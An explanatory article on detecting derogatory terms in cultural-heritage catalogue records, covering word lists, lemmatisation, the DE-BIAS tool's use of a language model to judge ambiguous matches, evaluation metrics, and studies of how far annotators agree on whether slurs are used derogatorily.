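# Using a language model to judge whether a flagged word is used derogatorily

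## What is being judged, and why is a word list not enough?

Derogatory language detection is the natural language processing task of finding words in a text that disparage people because of their ethnicity, religion, sexuality, gender or disability. Social media companies use it on users' posts, and museums and archives use it on catalogue descriptions, some of them a century old. Many detection programs start from a vocabulary, a curated list of potentially offensive terms with a description of each, and flag every occurrence of a listed term. Many listed terms are also ordinary words, so a newer design passes each doubtful match to a language model. The model receives the surrounding text and the vocabulary's explanation of why the term can offend, then classifies that use of the term as offensive or not.

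DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project for museum and archive records, built one of these newer tools, and some of the words in its vocabulary also have ordinary uses. "Race" can refer to the contested idea of human races or to a motor race. "Ape" is a zoological word that racists have also applied to people of African and Asian descent. *D3.2 Report on the functionality of the DE-BIAS tool* (Menis and Liartis, 2024) gives the German example "Mohr", which is an offensive word for a Black person and also a surname. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vocabulary has 687 terms in five languages. About a quarter of the terms are ambiguous, meaning that they are offensive in some contexts and neutral in others.

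### How a match can be innocent

Sometimes the word has a completely different meaning. Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023), in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, searched Wikidata, an art thesaurus and two lexical databases for terms that museum professionals had judged problematic. "Primitive" appeared in "primitive society" but also in the programming term "primitive data type". "Colored" appeared in more than 10,000 entries, many of which concern colour.

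Proper names also cause false alarms. A search for "black" finds Jack Black, and the Italian surname Sordo is also the word for "deaf". Software can look for names and discard the matches inside them, but a word inside a name can still have the meaning it was flagged for. Nesterov and colleagues counted 9,665 occurrences of "colored" in Wikidata's main English labels, and 8,552 of them came from archival collections such as the records of soldiers in the 1st US Colored Infantry, a regiment from the American Civil War period whose name uses the word in its racial sense.

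A writer can also mention a word without using it, by quoting, reporting or discussing it. *Beyond the Conversation* (Moreno and Pérez-Navarro, 2021) gives the example of a parent who may have to say a slur to tell a child never to repeat it. Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur to express pride, closeness or shared identity. "Queer" is the standard English example. The DE-BIAS editors left it out of the Italian part of their vocabulary because Italian borrowed the word later and only with its positive meaning.

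Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, developed a finer classification with four main categories and twelve subcategories. They collected Reddit comments containing one of three slurs, against gay men, Black people and transgender people, and two annotators labelled each comment.

| Category | What it covers | Subcategories | Comments |
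|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Contempt for a person or group | Attribution, community focus, stand-alone slur, sexualization, self-deprecation | 20,531 |
| Appropriative | The targeted group uses the word for its own ends, and the word loses its derogatory force | Reclamation | 553 |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Anyone uses the word for some other end, and the word keeps its force | Counter-speech, direct quotation, discussion, recollection, sarcasm | 16,729 |
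| Homonym | An unrelated, harmless meaning | Homonym | 1,998 |

Attribution applies the slur to a particular person, while community focus disparages the whole group. Proper names are grouped with homonyms, whose examples include a hill in Massachusetts and car transmissions, which enthusiasts shorten to the same letters as the anti-transgender slur. Quotation, discussion and recollection are mentions or close to it, and so is most counter-speech ("that word is a slur, don't use it"). Sarcasm fits less well, since a sarcastic writer does use the word. Surprisingly, self-deprecation counts as derogatory use. A gay man who insults himself with the slur falls under that category, but one who applies it to himself with pride falls under reclamation, so the label can depend on tone alone.

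Only 52% of the comments were judged derogatory, even though these words are far harsher than "race" or "primitive". In this collection, the presence of one of them was little better than chance at indicating contempt. The 52% figure does not apply to Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately drew comments from communities that support the targeted groups as well as from hostile ones.

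Moreno and Pérez-Navarro argue that the form of a sentence never settles whether a slur derogates. In their view, that depends on whether the speaker knows the audience well enough to predict how it will take the word, and even a joke among trusted friends helps make the slur normal elsewhere. So a match can be innocent, in the sense that the writer disparages nobody with the term, and may still hurt a reader who comes across it.

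### Sense, attitude and acceptability

Asking whether a flagged word is derogatory combines three separate questions. The first is whether the word refers to a group of people here or to something else (sense). The second is whether the writer expresses contempt (attitude). The third is whether people today, above all the targeted group, would accept the word in this context (acceptability).

An old picture title shows that the questions of a word's sense, the writer's attitude and the word's acceptability can have different answers. Around 1906 the Dutch painter Simon Maris portrayed a girl of about twelve, seated in an armchair with a fan. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam listed the portrait in its 1976 catalogue as "Little N—", the noun being a colonial term for a Black woman. Lambrechts, in *From Young Woman with a Fan to Isabella*, traces that title back to a 1908 exhibition, where a newspaper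 critic called the picture "superbly painted" and admired its colouring. (Maris made several versions, so the critic may have seen another one.) The sense is clear, since the word refers to a Black girl. The critic's attitude, as far as the sentence shows, is admiration, at least for the painting. The museum judged the term unacceptable, concluding in 2015 that it was derogatory, and renamed the work *Young Woman with a Fan*, then *Isabella* after her name was found in the painter's papers. Lambrechts does not accept that the attitude was harmless, arguing that the title reduced the girl to a racial type and helped to perpetuate a colonial hierarchy.

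According to its *Terminology* page, the Rijksmuseum keeps all its old titles on file so that later readers can see how descriptions changed. The word therefore remains in the records as a mention, and a word list flags it there just as it flags the 1976 entry.

Philosophers have their own reasons for keeping the questions apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* treats a slur's force as independent of the speaker's attitude, so someone who professes love for Italians while calling them by a slur has still slurred them. Philosophers disagree about where this force comes from. Jeshion (2026) discusses theories that locate it outside the word's content, for instance in a taboo on saying the word at all. If the taboo theory is right, putting a slur in quotation marks does little to remove its force, and a program that flags every occurrence is more reasonable than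 it seems. Bolinger's *Contested Slurs* discusses terms that some speakers insist are harmless while others in the same community consider them slurs. For such terms, even the question of whether a use is acceptable may have no single answer.

Detection systems often combine all this into one label. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues say their module decides whether a term appears "in a derogatory manner", yet they ask the model about "contentious" use. "Contentious" is the project's word for language now seen as offensive, outdated or disputed, whatever the writer intended, and the two wordings could well produce opposite verdicts for the Maris title. By contrast, the annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, recorded the type of use and the target of each slur, and judged separately whether they would call the text hate speech.

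### What string matching can and cannot do

String matching means finding listed words in a text by comparing characters or word forms, without regard to meaning. The simplest version looks for the letters anywhere, so it finds "race" in "trace" and "ape" in "aperture". Matching only whole words avoids these errors but misses "races" and "apes". Programs therefore use lemmatisation to reduce each word to its dictionary form before matching. Menis and Liartis prefer this to stemming, a rougher technique that cuts off word endings. Stemming would match the noun "Colored" with any form of the verb, even in a sentence about Picasso colouring his sketches.

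Matching text against a word list is fast. In the 2025 tests, the DE-BIAS tool processed 15,112 characters a second on a single graphics card with its language model and name filter switched off. At that rate, the project's collection of 5 million records, about 690 million characters, takes about 13 hours. The same text and list always produce the same flags, and an archivist can trace each flag to one vocabulary entry. The method also catches every listed form that it can recognise.

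Recognition sometimes fails. In 2024 the English vocabulary contained only American spellings, so the British spelling "coloured" could be missed. Outdated slurs are rare in the general text on which lemmatisers are trained, and by 2025 the team had written 162 correction rules for words the software mishandled.

To measure such a program, researchers compare its flags with the verdicts of human readers. Suppose that readers check 1,000 catalogue records, with these invented results:

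| | Derogatory use | No derogatory use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 60 flags on harmless records are false positives, and the 30 derogatory records without a flag are misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 90 of 150, or 0.60. Recall is the share of derogatory records that the program flags, which is 90 of 120, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. It drops sharply when either figure is low, so a program gains little by flagging everything. Accuracy is a poor guide when so few records are derogatory. It is 91% here, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 88%.

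A disambiguation module then uses a language model to decide whether each flagged term is used in its offensive sense. It receives only the 150 flagged records. If it rightly discards 50 of the 60 false positives and wrongly discards 10 of the 90 correct flags, precision rises to 0.89, recall falls to 0.67 and F1 rises to 0.76. The model never receives the 30 misses, so however good it is, it cannot raise recall above the level set by string matching.

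Words that are not on the list can make that ceiling very low. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) ran lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities over existing collections of labelled posts. In one collection, AbuseEval, 764 abusive posts contained a listed word and 2,163 contained none, so the lists matched about 26% of the abusive posts. They also matched 583 posts that annotators had labelled normal. The 26% is not a recall figure for a tool like the DE-BIAS one, because abuse in general is a broader category than the derogatory use of particular terms. Many test sets cannot show how much a list misses. In a second collection, only 220 of 24,783 posts lacked a listed word, because its makers had gathered the posts by searching for such words. The DE-BIAS team built its test set largely from matches, so it reported precision but not recall.

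### A short history: from lists to language models

During the 2010s, researchers relied on word lists even when training classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. The data for *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) began with tweets that counted as hateful because they contained one of 20 slurs. The researchers had first removed ambiguous words from the list, such as an old name for Roma people that had also come to suggest a bohemian lifestyle. Classifiers trained on keyword-heavy data learned to treat certain words as hateful in themselves.

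Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured how often a classifier mistakes ordinary uses of identity terms for hate speech. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018 that needs further training for each task, on posts from the social network Gab. They then tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing identity terms such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", and assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. BERT classified more than one in five articles as hate speech. Deleting the identity terms from the Gab data raised accuracy on the articles from 78% to 90% but lowered recall on the Gab posts from 67% to 60%. Another method penalised the model during training for giving those terms weight independent of their context. With a strong penalty, the model also reached 90% on the articles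 and kept its recall on Gab, but its precision there fell from 70% to 64%.

In the same year, Kurrek and colleagues used Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to score 100 comments from each of their categories. Reclaimed and other non-derogatory uses scored as high as the insults. A comment telling someone that a word is a slur scored 0.953 out of 1.

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or word fragment at a time. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. It can contain a term, an explanation of why the term can offend, a passage, and the question of whether the term offends in that passage. Menis and Liartis used such models because a trained classifier would have needed tens or even hundreds of labelled examples for every term, which was more expert work than the project's schedule allowed. The vocabulary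 already had an issue description for each term, explaining why and when it offends, and this could go straight into the prompt.

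## How does a language model decide whether a matched word is used derogatorily?

The DE-BIAS tool's vocabulary, code and prompts are public, so anyone can follow how it reaches a decision. Conventional language-processing software first splits the text into words, reduces them to dictionary forms, compares them with the vocabulary and drops matches that belong to names. Only then, if a remaining match is an ambiguous term, does the program ask the language model a yes-or-no question about it. According to Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, by 2025 the tool had processed more than 7.9 million records on Europeana, a website that brings together the collections of over 3,200 European institutions, and had added more than 77,000 annotations to those records.

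### What the vocabulary contains

Each vocabulary entry has a term, an issue description and usually a note on proper use or a suggested replacement. According to the issue description for "Caucasian", the word goes back to the German anthropologist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who in the late 18th century idealised the Caucasus as the origin of the "white race", and critics now object to the word's imprecision and its roots in outdated racial theories. In a separate note, the editors advise caution when applying the word to people, but call it unproblematic for people from the Caucasus region. They suggest "White" as a replacement.

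The 687 terms share 530 issue descriptions, because synonyms, spelling variants, and masculine and feminine forms can have the same description. English has 220 terms, German 163, Dutch 161, French 75 and Italian 68. The editors drew on more than 170 sources, including glossaries, dictionaries and research publications, and held 12 sessions with more than 60 people in total, who were members of the communities concerned or their allies. According to Rose and Isaac's *The DE-BIAS Vocabulary and Knowledge Graph*, the German sessions dealt with antisemitic language, the English and Italian ones with gender and sexuality, and the Dutch and French ones with migration and the colonial past. Participants could discuss only some of the terms in depth. An Italian term about migration, for instance, is based on written sources and the editors' judgement, because the Italian sessions had a different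 topic.

Each language has its own list, and the editors did not simply translate terms from one list to another. For instance, "queer", which has a history as an insult in English, is in the English list but not the Italian one. The advice for equivalent terms can also differ. For both English "sapphic" and Italian "saffico", the editors advise following the preferences of the people concerned, but they advise against using the word as a noun only in the Italian entry.

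In *Editorial Guidelines for the DE-BIAS Vocabulary*, Rose and Welter ask editors to write issue descriptions at a lower-secondary reading level and to keep them between 20 and 90 words so that they fit in a small pop-up window on the website. The language model therefore works from a text that the editors wrote mainly for museum visitors.

For ambiguous terms, the editors must describe the offensive use as clearly as possible. Rose and Welter give the example of "coconut", which is offensive as a word for people of Hispanic or South Asian descent, among others, but harmless as the name of a plant. Editors should mention the harmless uses too, but if there are too many to list, Rose and Isaac allow them to explain only the offensive ones. The model must then infer the word's other meanings.

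Editors may also describe a word's harmless use in the note on proper use, as they did for "Caucasian". The version of the tool that Menis and Liartis described in September 2024 took only the issue description from the vocabulary, but by 2025 the model received the note as well. Without the note, the model would have received a history of racial theory along with a caption about Caucasian villagers, and no indication that the word is acceptable there.

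### Three ways of treating a term

Two markers in the vocabulary control what the tool does with a match. If the editors marked the term as ambiguous, the tool consults the language model. If they marked it as excluded from detection, the tool ignores it. A term with neither marker gets a flag every time it occurs outside a name. (In a reference table at the back of their document, Rose and Isaac swap the definitions of the two markers. Their main text has them the right way round.)

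Excluded terms remain in the vocabulary for people to read. In the preface to the English list, DE-BIAS (2024) explains that the tool kept flagging these terms wrongly because judging them takes context that the records often lacked. The editors recognised that, for some words, a sentence or two of catalogue text is not enough for either a person or a tool to judge.

The model judges only the roughly 170 terms marked as ambiguous. The tool flags any other listed term without checking how it is used. A curator's note that quotes an unmarked slur to explain that an earlier catalogue used it therefore gets the same flag as the old catalogue entry.

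Rose and Isaac also list a marker for adjectives and verbs that are contentious only when used as nouns. For example, many people who accept "a disabled man" object to "the disabled". Software that identifies parts of speech could check this without a language model, but the marker was not yet in use.

### The older knowledge graph

DE-BIAS took the basic structure of its vocabulary from *A Knowledge Graph of Contentious Terminology for Inclusive Representation of Cultural Heritage* (2023), by Nesterov, Hollink and colleagues. A knowledge graph is a database that stores things together with the relations between them. This one contains 75 English and 83 Dutch contentious terms from the glossaries in *Words Matter*, a guide from the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures, in a form that software can search. The researchers did not change the museum's judgements, and they checked their design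 with two experts who had worked on the guide.

In this graph, an "issue" holds the explanation and connects to one or more contentious terms and to suggestions for handling them. Each term has its own identifier, because *Words Matter* sometimes suggests a word in one entry and treats it as contentious in another. The researchers linked the terms by hand to entries in Wikidata, the WordNet dictionary database and two museum thesauri, choosing entries that used the word in the same sense as the guide. They found 275 links.

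The DE-BIAS team kept the issues, terms and suggestions. It added German, French and Italian, a classification by type of bias, the sources behind the entries, and the markers that control detection. Such databases commonly give every concept a "preferred label", but the team didn't want to call an offensive word "preferred", so it gave each issue a title instead.

### From a record to a list of matches

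Before processing any records, the tool uses language software to reduce the vocabulary terms to their dictionary forms, then indexes them by their first word. Looking up a word therefore takes about the same time however large the vocabulary gets.

The first step in processing a record is tokenisation, which divides the text into words and punctuation marks, called tokens. German and Dutch need an extra step because they can join several words into one. For example, a program that compares whole words would not find "Rasse" in "Rassenkunde" (the study of races). A compound splitter therefore looks for the parts of such words in a dictionary and applies rules for the endings that join them. In September 2024 it worked only for German. The team later adapted it to Dutch with a different dictionary and different plural rules, and had to restrict it because it split too many words and produced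 false matches.

The tool then uses Stanza, a free package of language software from Stanford University, to find the dictionary forms of words, a step called lemmatisation. The dictionary form can depend on the sentence, since "departed" can be a noun for the dead or the past tense of "depart". Stanza works with the letters of a word, so it can often infer the dictionary form of a word that was not in its training data, which helps with antiquated slurs. Menis and Liartis cite Stanza's own accuracy figures, which are at least 96.6% for English and between 87.1% and 98.4% for Italian, depending on the test text. These figures may be too high for the rare words in the vocabulary.

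The tool then compares the tokens with the vocabulary and accepts only exact matches. The team rejected searching for terms inside other words because of false matches like "race" in "trace". Compound splitting is less crude because the parts have to be words themselves. The team also decided against approximate matching because cataloguers, unlike people on social media, have no reason to disguise slurs by replacing letters with digits.

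Exact matching only finds candidates. If a term has several words, they must all appear in the same order with nothing in between. For example, "missing link" is in the English vocabulary, so the tool would match it in "the missing link in the railway" but not in "the missing railway link", although the two phrases mean the same and neither is offensive.

### Removing names

Stanza performs named-entity recognition, the automatic detection of names, on the same text separately from the matching. It identifies names by their form and surroundings, without consulting a list of known people or places. The tool then discards every match inside the name of a person, organisation, place, building, product, historical event, work of art or law, so it avoids flagging somebody called Mohr.

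The language model could also recognise names, but it is much slower, so the team placed the name filter first. If the filter removes a match by mistake, that match never reaches the language model. Such mistakes are fairly common, since Menis and Liartis cite F1 scores for Stanza's name recognition of 82% to 85% in German and 89% to 95% in Dutch.

Even when the software identifies a name correctly, the filter can cause the tool to miss a derogatory use. The filter removes names of works of art, and museum records contain many of these. If the software recognises an old painting title within a longer description, the tool discards an offensive word in that title without passing it to the model. A surname is rarely related to the word's offensive meaning, but a descriptive title like the one the Rijksmuseum removed from Maris's portrait uses the word in exactly that sense.

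### What the model receives and how it answers

For each remaining match with an ambiguous term, the program fills in a prompt template. The prompt opens with a statement that the term can be contentious in some contexts, followed by the explanation from the vocabulary. The rest of the prompt consists of the question whether the term is "used in a contentious manner in the following text", an instruction to answer yes or no, and the text itself. The team translated the template into all five languages.

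Rose and Liartis explain in *How to use the DE-BIAS tool* that this text is a single field of the record, such as the complete title or description. The model does not receive the other fields or a picture of the object, so a title that is clear to anyone looking at the picture may be unclear to the model. The template also has no place for the date. Rose and Isaac wanted the issue descriptions to cover changes in a word's meaning, so that the tool could flag a term regardless of the record's age, which is often unknown.

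To answer, the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots usually choose among the more likely ones partly at random, which makes their writing more varied. Menis and Liartis switched this randomness off, so the model always picks the most probable option. In an invented example, if "yes" has a probability of 55% and "no" has 40%, the model answers "yes", just as it would if "yes" had 99%.

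The tool keeps the flag if the model answers "yes" and removes it if the model answers "no". In the 2024 version, any other answer also removed the flag by default, though operators could change this. The model gives no reasons, because the team found that longer answers slowed the tool too much.

Without randomness, the same model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, though that answer may be wrong. Changing the model or rewording the issue description can still change a verdict. The team archives the models it uses so that it can reproduce earlier results.

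The team runs the model on its own server. In 2024 it chose Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI whose parameters anyone can download. The full model did not fit in the graphics card's memory, so the team used a version that stores each parameter in about three bits, which somewhat reduces its quality. Even this version filled 99% of the memory. Menis and Liartis point out that developers train chat models to avoid producing hateful text, which can make the models worse at other tasks, so a politer model is not necessarily better at detecting offensive language.

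The question in the prompt relies heavily on the vocabulary. For the project's standard examples, "race", "ape", "coconut" and "Caucasian", the answer depends mainly on what the word refers to, so an issue description that distinguishes people from plants or animals gives the model most of the information it needs. The template has no general instruction for quotations, irony or the identity of the speaker. An individual entry can include one, such as a note that a term is acceptable only if people use it for themselves, but it is rarely clear from a catalogue description whether they do.

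The web application that Rose and Liartis describe uses only string matching unless the user turns on the name filter or the model. In the test environment for institutions that supply records to Europeana, both are on by default.

### "Race" in two captions

The table follows two invented captions through the tool. The model's answers are illustrative and do not come from an actual run.

| Step | Caption about a motor race | Caption about human types |
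|---|---|---|
| Text | Mechanics refuel a car between races at Brooklands, 1926. | Plaster heads showing the races of mankind, with traces of paint, about 1900. |
| Tokenisation | 11 tokens, counting punctuation | 16 tokens, counting punctuation |
| Compound splitting | Not needed in English | Not needed in English |
| Lemmatisation | "races" becomes "race" | "races" becomes "race" and "traces" becomes "trace" |
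| Exact matching | "race" matches | "race" matches, "trace" does not |
| Name filter | "Brooklands" is a name, but the match lies outside it and stays | No names, so the match stays |
| Ambiguity marker | "Race" is ambiguous, so the model gets a prompt | "Race" is ambiguous, so the model gets a prompt |
| Model's answer (illustrative) | No | Yes |
| Result | The tool removes the flag | The tool keeps the flag |

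Each caption contains one match with an ambiguous term, so both have the same status until the model answers. The two prompts give the same explanation of the term, which would be similar to Rose and Liartis's statement in their manual that the word is contested as a way of categorising humans by physical features but unproblematic in racing sports. The prompts differ only in their captions, with "mechanics", "refuel" and "car" in one fitting the racing sense, and "plaster heads" and "mankind" in the other fitting the contested sense.

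For the second caption, the tool leaves the text unchanged and creates an annotation with the word's position, up to 50 characters of text on either side and a link to the vocabulary entry. A reader can then look up why the word is contentious.

If the first caption mentioned "the 1908 New York to Paris Race", the name filter might recognise an event and remove the match before it reached the model, which would give the same result in less time. A caption such as "Leaflet disputing the existence of human races, 1950" is harder to judge, because it uses the word in its contested sense but the leaflet rejects the idea behind it. The prompt's wording allows the model to judge by the sense of the word, in which case it should answer "yes", or by whether the writer endorses the idea, in which case it should answer "no".

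### Why the team did not train a classifier

Deciding between the two meanings of "race" is an old problem in language processing called word sense disambiguation. The usual solution starts with a model like BERT, which turns each occurrence of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Occurrences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A classifier then compares a new occurrence with examples that people have labelled and assigns it the meaning whose examples it resembles most.

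Such a classifier needs labelled examples for every term, because examples of "race" are little help in classifying "coconut". With about 170 ambiguous terms, the team would have needed about 8,500 labelled passages at 50 examples per term, or 17,000 at 100. The 145 people later recruited to check the tool's output judged a little over 3,000 matches, which is between four and five per term across the whole vocabulary.

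The timetable made this even harder. The community sessions had to settle much of the vocabulary before the technical work could begin, and nobody could label examples of a term until it was on the list. Many of the terms are also rare in catalogue records, so annotators would have had to search for examples.

A prompt makes it easy to add terms later. An editor writes an entry and marks it as ambiguous if necessary, and the tool can use it without further training. Institutions can also load a different vocabulary without changing the program.

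This convenience has drawbacks besides slower processing. Labelled examples show whether a system works for a particular term, so without them a team may not notice that one of its descriptions misleads the model. The quality of the verdict also depends heavily on a text of 90 words or fewer that was written for another purpose. Testing every ambiguous term separately would have reduced this concern, but the team had only four or five judgements per term, which is too few.

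### An earlier attempt with word vectors

Before the DE-BIAS tool existed, Nesterov and colleagues faced much the same problem in their study of Wikidata and three other databases. They found more than 203,000 occurrences of contentious terms in English and 47,000 in Dutch, many with harmless meanings. They had no labelled examples either, and ready-made programs for linking words to meanings could not handle the size and variety of the data.

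They started from the entries that they had matched to the terms by hand. For each term, they collected the words in the names and descriptions of these entries, which gave them a sample of the vocabulary that surrounds the contentious sense. They did the same for every entry their search had found. A language package called spaCy supplied a vector for each word, and the researchers averaged the vectors in each collection. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the average for the contentious sense, **b**, and the average for the entry in question, **c**:

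cos(**b**, **c**) = (**b** · **c**) / (|**b**| |**c**|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The first stands for words about people and the second for words about colour, and **b** is (4, 1) for the contentious sense of "colored". An entry about soldiers with the vector (3, 1) has a similarity of 13 / (√17 × √10), or about 1.00. An entry about glass with the vector (1, 4) has a similarity of 8 / 17, or 0.47.

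Nesterov and colleagues discarded entries that scored below 0.5 and kept at most the ten highest-scoring ones for each term in each database, which left 2,307 entries. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 240 and judged that 72% used the term in the intended sense. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

So more than a quarter of the entries were wrong even among the best candidates. The figure doesn't cover the far larger number of entries that the researchers discarded, many of which must have used a term in its contentious sense. Keeping ten entries per term is a sensible way to collect material for a study, but it would not work for a tool that is supposed to flag every contentious use in a catalogue.

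The researchers also tried the explanations from *Words Matter* in place of the words from the matched entries, and got worse results, probably because averaging ignores word order and negation. An explanation that a word is offensive for people but not for art contains words about both, so its average vector lies between them. A language model receives the explanation as connected sentences, so it can use a condition such as the one in the "Caucasian" entry. But Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did not try the vector method on their own records, so there is no direct measurement of how much better a language model uses the same explanations.

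## How far do people agree on what is derogatory?

Researchers measure a detection tool against readers' judgments, but readers do not always agree. If three of five readers consider a use derogatory, researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct. A model that answers "no" is then marked wrong, although two readers gave the same answer. Such a passage may have no single right answer, and the model's score depends partly on who labelled the passages.

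### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of texts to which annotators give the same label, but it can mislead when one label is much more common. Two people who consider almost everything harmless will agree most of the time, even if they never pick out the same derogatory posts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random, D_e:

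α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Suppose two annotators label ten posts. They both choose "derogatory" for one post and "not derogatory" for seven, and they split on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. They used "derogatory" 4 times and "not derogatory" 16 times in total, so two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19), or 0.34. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.34, or 0.41, even though the two agree on 80% of the posts. If they had both chosen "derogatory" for four posts and "not derogatory" for four, and still split on two, alpha would be 0.62.

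Real datasets show a similar gap. Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak (2024) describe hate speech data in three languages on which annotators agreed about 80% of the time, with an alpha of about 0.6. Researchers commonly regard an alpha of 0.80 as high.

### Contentious words in old newspapers

Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Contentiousness*, tested agreement on the kind of vocabulary that museums worry about. Their Contentious Terms in Context Corpus has 2,715 passages from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, each containing at least one potentially contentious word. They took 91 words from *Words Matter*, the museum guide behind the later knowledge graph. The guide lists 78 of these as contentious, at least in some contexts, and recommends the other 13 as replacements. The researchers spread the sample across words, decades and newspapers, and favoured passages with common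 sequences of text because the scanned pages had many text-recognition errors.

Annotators read five-sentence passages and decided whether the flagged word in each was contentious. They could also answer "I don't know" or mark the text as illegible. Humanities scholars labelled 150 passages, with six or seven people per passage. The 416 crowd workers, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, labelled 2,570 passages. Without the "don't know" and "illegible" answers, alpha was 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 for the scholars' three batches, and mostly between 0.35 and 0.45 for the crowd workers.

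Removing the 83 crowd workers who agreed least with the others raised the median alpha from 0.39 to 0.50. That is close to the scholars' level, but the method is partly circular, since removing dissenters raises agreement whether they were careless or saw the words differently. The scholars had been unanimous on five check passages, but only 40% of the crowd agreed with them on one of these and 56% on another.

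The surrounding text often changed the verdict. For 52 of the 91 words, the majority found the word contentious in some passages and acceptable in others. All seven annotators of one article objected to its use of "barbaren" (barbarians) for everyone who was not Chinese, but all eight annotators of a socialist appeal accepted the word in a promise of revenge by propaganda and not "with the barbarians' weapons". The word itself also mattered, since majorities judged six words contentious in every passage and eleven in none. One of the eleven was "allochtoon", a word for people of foreign descent, although the museum guide lists it as contentious.

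Overall, only 18% of the passages had a majority for "contentious", although most of the words came from a list of contentious terms. By these readers' standards, a program that flagged every listed word would usually have been wrong. These results don't show whether the people described by the words would agree, because Brate and colleagues collected no demographic data on the scholars and did not use the data they had on the crowd.

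### Slurs judged by the groups they target

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the researchers asked members of the targeted groups to label 100 English posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they labelled. Six people labelled the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. The researchers recruited them through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and did not intend them to be representative.

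The annotators saw only the text of a post. They decided whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and in what context it appeared, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word. They also said whether, if the author belonged to the group, the use would be "pride" reclamation, "insular" reclamation (camaraderie within the group) or neither. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, once for an author from the group and once for an outsider.

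| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Alpha: type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Alpha: target | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Alpha: main context | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Alpha: report if the author is in the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha: report if the author is an outsider | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, author in the group | 29% | 24% | 41% |
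| Answers in favour of reporting, author an outsider | 56% | 54% | 56% |

Annotators generally agreed most on whether the use was derogatory, but even there, agreement was slightly below the Dutch crowd workers' median of 0.39 for the b-word and half that median for the n-word. They agreed much less on whether the use was reclaimed. Merging the two types of reclamation barely helped, and for the n-word it lowered alpha to about −0.03. Some annotators could not imagine a reclaimed reading of certain posts.

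Answers depended heavily on the imagined author's identity. For the n-word, the share of answers in favour of reporting more than doubled when the author was an outsider. A program that receives only the text therefore lacks a fact that changes many people's decisions. The researchers still oppose predicting authors' identities, because they consider it a form of surveillance.

Annotators also distinguished derogatory language from language they wanted reported. They called the f-word derogatory in 57% of their answers but would have reported only 29% of the posts by members of the group. Their instructions counted mock rudeness as derogatory, so a friendly insult could be derogatory without being hate speech. A model that correctly judges whether a word is derogatory has therefore not determined whether annotators would report the post.

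Alpha can be near zero even when each annotator follows a clear rule rather than answering at random. If three of six annotators always want the n-word reported when an outsider uses it, and the other three never do, alpha is about −0.2. A similar split may explain part of the −0.06 in the table, though the study does not give each annotator's reporting rate.

Interviews with seven annotators suggest that their personal histories affected how they labelled posts. A trans interviewee considered the f-word the language of cisgender gay men and did not reclaim it. Both interviewees who had labelled the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, while those who had labelled the b-word said that younger speakers often reclaim it. Missing context also contributed to disagreement. One reader took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it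 was nonsense. The study's design probably lowered agreement further, since annotators had no training and were told to answer from their own experience.

The researchers then compared the reporting answers with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Kurrek and colleagues had tested in 2020. They calculated the average distance between its score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the distance was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective's scores were much closer to how people judge posts by outsiders. Every n-word post scored at least 0.40. For the f-word, the distance was about 0.3 whether or not the author was in the group. For the b-word, it was 0.18 if the author was in the group and 0.22 if not. One post used the British slang word for cigarettes to talk about smoking 20 of them, and its score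 was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author was in the group.

### What a majority label hides

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five trained annotators. The annotators were unanimous on 4,535 tweets, split four to one on 3,156 and split three to two on 3,062. The majority label does not show these differences. Of the 3,368 tweets it marks as offensive, only 866 had five votes for "offensive", while 1,389 had three, so one changed vote would have reversed the label.

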